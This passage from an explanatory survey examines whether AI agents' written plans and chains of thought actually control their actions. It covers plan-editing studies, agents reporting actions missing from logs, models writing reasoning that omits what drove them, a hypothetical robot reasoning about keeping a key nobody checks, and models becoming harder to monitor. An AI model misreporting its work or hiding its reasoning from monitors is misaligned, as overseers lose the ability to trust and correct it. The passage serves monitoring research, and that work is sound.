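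The trained model chose correctly in 86.5% of the pairs when it wrote its own reasoning and in 80.75% when it had to choose without any. The reasoning helped, but the model could usually pick the right action without it. This is another instance of the overdetermination problem, because the preference that produced the agent's text might have produced the same action anyway.

The training makes an agent safer by helping it resist bad arguments, but it may also make it harder for people to correct the agent by editing its reasoning.

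*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning also drives the decisions of navigation models that think before they act. To check that a model wasn't just copying the words "turn right" from the inserted text without following the argument, the researchers kept the text plausible and reversed only the direction in its conclusion. But a model that copied the last direction it read would also go the wrong way, so this test shows the influence of the conclusion more clearly than that of the argument before it.

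An agent can write down a relevant fact and then ignore it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction, chose that direction anyway and hit the wall. Replacing the opening of an agent's reasoning, or inserting a single suggested action, strongly changed which action it preferred. But that preference usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, and corrections to the agent's beliefs around that time rarely coincided with a change of action. The second half of the reasoning may therefore describe the situation accurately but contribute little to the choice.

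### Editing a coding agent's plan

Those experiments changed the reasoning before a single decision. In the largest test on whole tasks, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) edited the plans of coding agents and analysed 21,120 runs. The agents fixed reported bugs in real software using SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run code. Its standard plan has four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The study tested this plan, no plan, and six variations.

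To measure how closely an agent followed its plan, they combined three scores:

$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

PPC is the share of the plan's steps that the agent carries out at least once. POC is the largest share of the plan's steps that first occur in the right order. PPF falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of step that are not in the plan. An agent that writes its test before looking at the code, but otherwise follows the standard plan, scores 1 on PPC, 0.75 on POC and 1 on PPF, which gives 0.91 overall.

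Two of the four models responded quite differently:

| Change to the plan | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Mostly kept to the standard four steps | Mostly found the code and patched it, and did little else |
| "Reproduce the bug" removed | Often reproduced it anyway | Rarely reproduced it |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Still reproduced the bug first | Often went straight to the patch |

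If the written plan controlled the order of Devstral-small's work, moving the patch step earlier in the plan should have changed that order. On the bugs it fixed, its average order score was 0.75, the same score an agent would get by following the original order every time. Someone who saw only the standard runs could easily have concluded that Devstral-small worked in this order because its plan listed the steps that way.

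The plan did have some influence. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted only the reproduction step than with no plan. DeepSeek-V3's behaviour after the reordering is harder to interpret, because going straight to the patch matched both the new plan and its usual behaviour.

Removing the whole plan lowered the number of bugs each model fixed, even for models that had followed it poorly. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drops, but its failures on the edited plans had little to do with the plans' content. It produced badly formatted commands on 349 of the 497 main test problems when the researchers removed the reproduction step, and on 413 when they added a harmless summary at the end.

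Developers wrote these plans, so the experiment tests whether agents follow instructions, not whether they follow plans they wrote themselves. The models are also well behind the current frontier. The result that probably generalises best is that training can teach an agent its own workflow, which may match the written plan until someone edits the plan.

### How long a plan keeps its influence

All four models fixed more bugs when Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps. The researchers suspect that a plan loses influence as more text follows it.

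Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this inside the network, using plans that the agents wrote themselves. They asked an agent playing ALFWorld to state its plan before its second action. Later they replayed the same run, with the same actions and observations, but left out the request and the plan. Just before each action, they compared the network's internal activity in the two versions, h_A and h_B:

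$$1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

The result is 0 if the two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average over 80 tasks was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

The measurement shows how much having the plan in its history affects the network, and this effect varies between models. In a smaller set of runs with the reasoning model Qwen3, the measured difference grew over time, to about 0.13. These results do not show that the agent had forgotten its plan, because the replay still included its thoughts from the first action onwards, which could repeat parts of the plan. The two histories also differed in length.

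Mehta and Datta also tried shortening the agent's history, as developers often must in long tasks. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. It succeeded in 22.0% when it could see only its instructions and the latest four messages, and in 20.7% when it could also see its plan. The agent evidently needed a record of what it had already found and done, which a plan written at the start cannot contain.

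Losing that record can cause strange behaviour in products people use. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 255 bug reports about agents, 108 of which involved errors that produced no warning. In one report, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had edited several files when its program condensed the history into a short summary that omitted the edits. The agent then wrote a new plan, as if it had just started. The plan looked sensible, and only someone who checked the files could tell that it was based on a mistaken account of the work already done.

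In another report, the agent described starting a server, opening the browser's developer tools and checking the network traffic. The program had no record of any of these. When a log of an agent's commands is available, the agent's written text is poor evidence of what it did.

### More work without writing

The written plan matters most when the agent can't do the task without it, but models are becoming less dependent on writing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought if their *base model*, the network before the later stages of training, is better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly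 solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A second worry is that a model could write one plan and follow another. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) gave some reassurance. The researchers asked 13 models to shape their reasoning in ways such as avoiding particular words, and the success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut this ability by more than a factor of ten.

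Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also increase it, as can training on text written by other models. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the training tasks, but the earlier result is no longer a reason to expect that more training will generally keep the text honest. A model's ability to avoid a word when asked is also only a rough proxy for its ability to hide a plan. Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures imperfect but still conclude that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

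### Why the plans are still worth reading

Written plans are still useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors caught misbehaviour better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the agent's actions. A PPO network produces nothing comparable for a monitor to read. If the delivery robot writes "nobody checks the key cabinet, so I will keep the key", a person can stop it before it acts, even if the text leaves out many of its reasons.

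Reassuring text deserves less weight than alarming text, because models in the hint experiments often wrote ordinary-looking arguments that never mentioned the hint.

The quality of the text also depends on how developers train the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may make that reasoning reflect its decisions less faithfully. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to keep as much information about their output as possible in the chain of thought, which made it easier for monitors to predict the models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks.

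### Handing the plan to a checker

Another approach is to stop relying on the model's own account. In *LLM-Modulo*, the language model proposes a plan and separate programs check it. If the model proposes "take A" for the delivery robot, a checker looks up the precondition, finds that door A is locked and rejects the plan. The model might then propose "take B", which passes. If another program carries out exactly the steps that passed, the plan controls the robot by design, so nobody has to infer this from the text.

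Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use a checker to find where a plan goes wrong. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model writes its plan in a fixed format that includes intermediate steps, such as listing the moves available from a certain square.
2. A simulator carries out the plan until it reaches the first move that the rules forbid. It ignores everything after that, because later errors may only be consequences of the first.
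3. A program works out the correct answer for the step that failed, for example that only north and south are possible from square (3, 4), and adds it to the model's instructions as an example.
4. After up to 60 practice problems, the instructions stay fixed, and the model plans without the checker.

They tested this with DeepSeek V3 on an 8-by-8 grid divided into two rooms by a wall:

| Method | Plans that break no rule | Plans that reach the goal | Shortest possible plans |
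|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 20,000 characters of solved examples | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Most common of five answers | 59% | 45% | 43% |
| Fixed format, no corrections | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Fixed format, 60 practice problems | 89% | 89% | 77% |

About 2,000 characters of corrections helped the model far more than ten times as much text of complete solutions. A complete solution shows that a plan works, but the model still has to infer why each step was allowed. Stronger models would presumably make fewer mistakes on such a small grid, but the method for finding the first error does not depend on the model.

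Eleven per cent of the plans still broke a rule. A checker that also ran at the time of use would catch these plans and could identify the step and the rule it broke, which is more than a technician can learn from a policy network. The checker would not explain why the model proposed that step, and checking only the rules would not reveal that a plan is wasteful.

To compare routes, engineers can use the language model only to translate a request into a goal and a list of facts, and have a planner search for the optimal plan. People can ask the planner contrastive questions, and the language model's mistakes, such as leaving the parcel out of the goal, are confined to a few lines that people can read.

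Many of the tasks people now give to agents have no complete list of actions, preconditions and effects. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a partial substitute for such a list. The model declares what kind of plan it will use, such as a fixed sequence or a search. An ordinary program then passes the task to a matching executor, and a verifier checks that the execution follows the declared structure. When an agent repairs software, engineers can also check whether the tests pass and whether each command the agent reports appears in the log.
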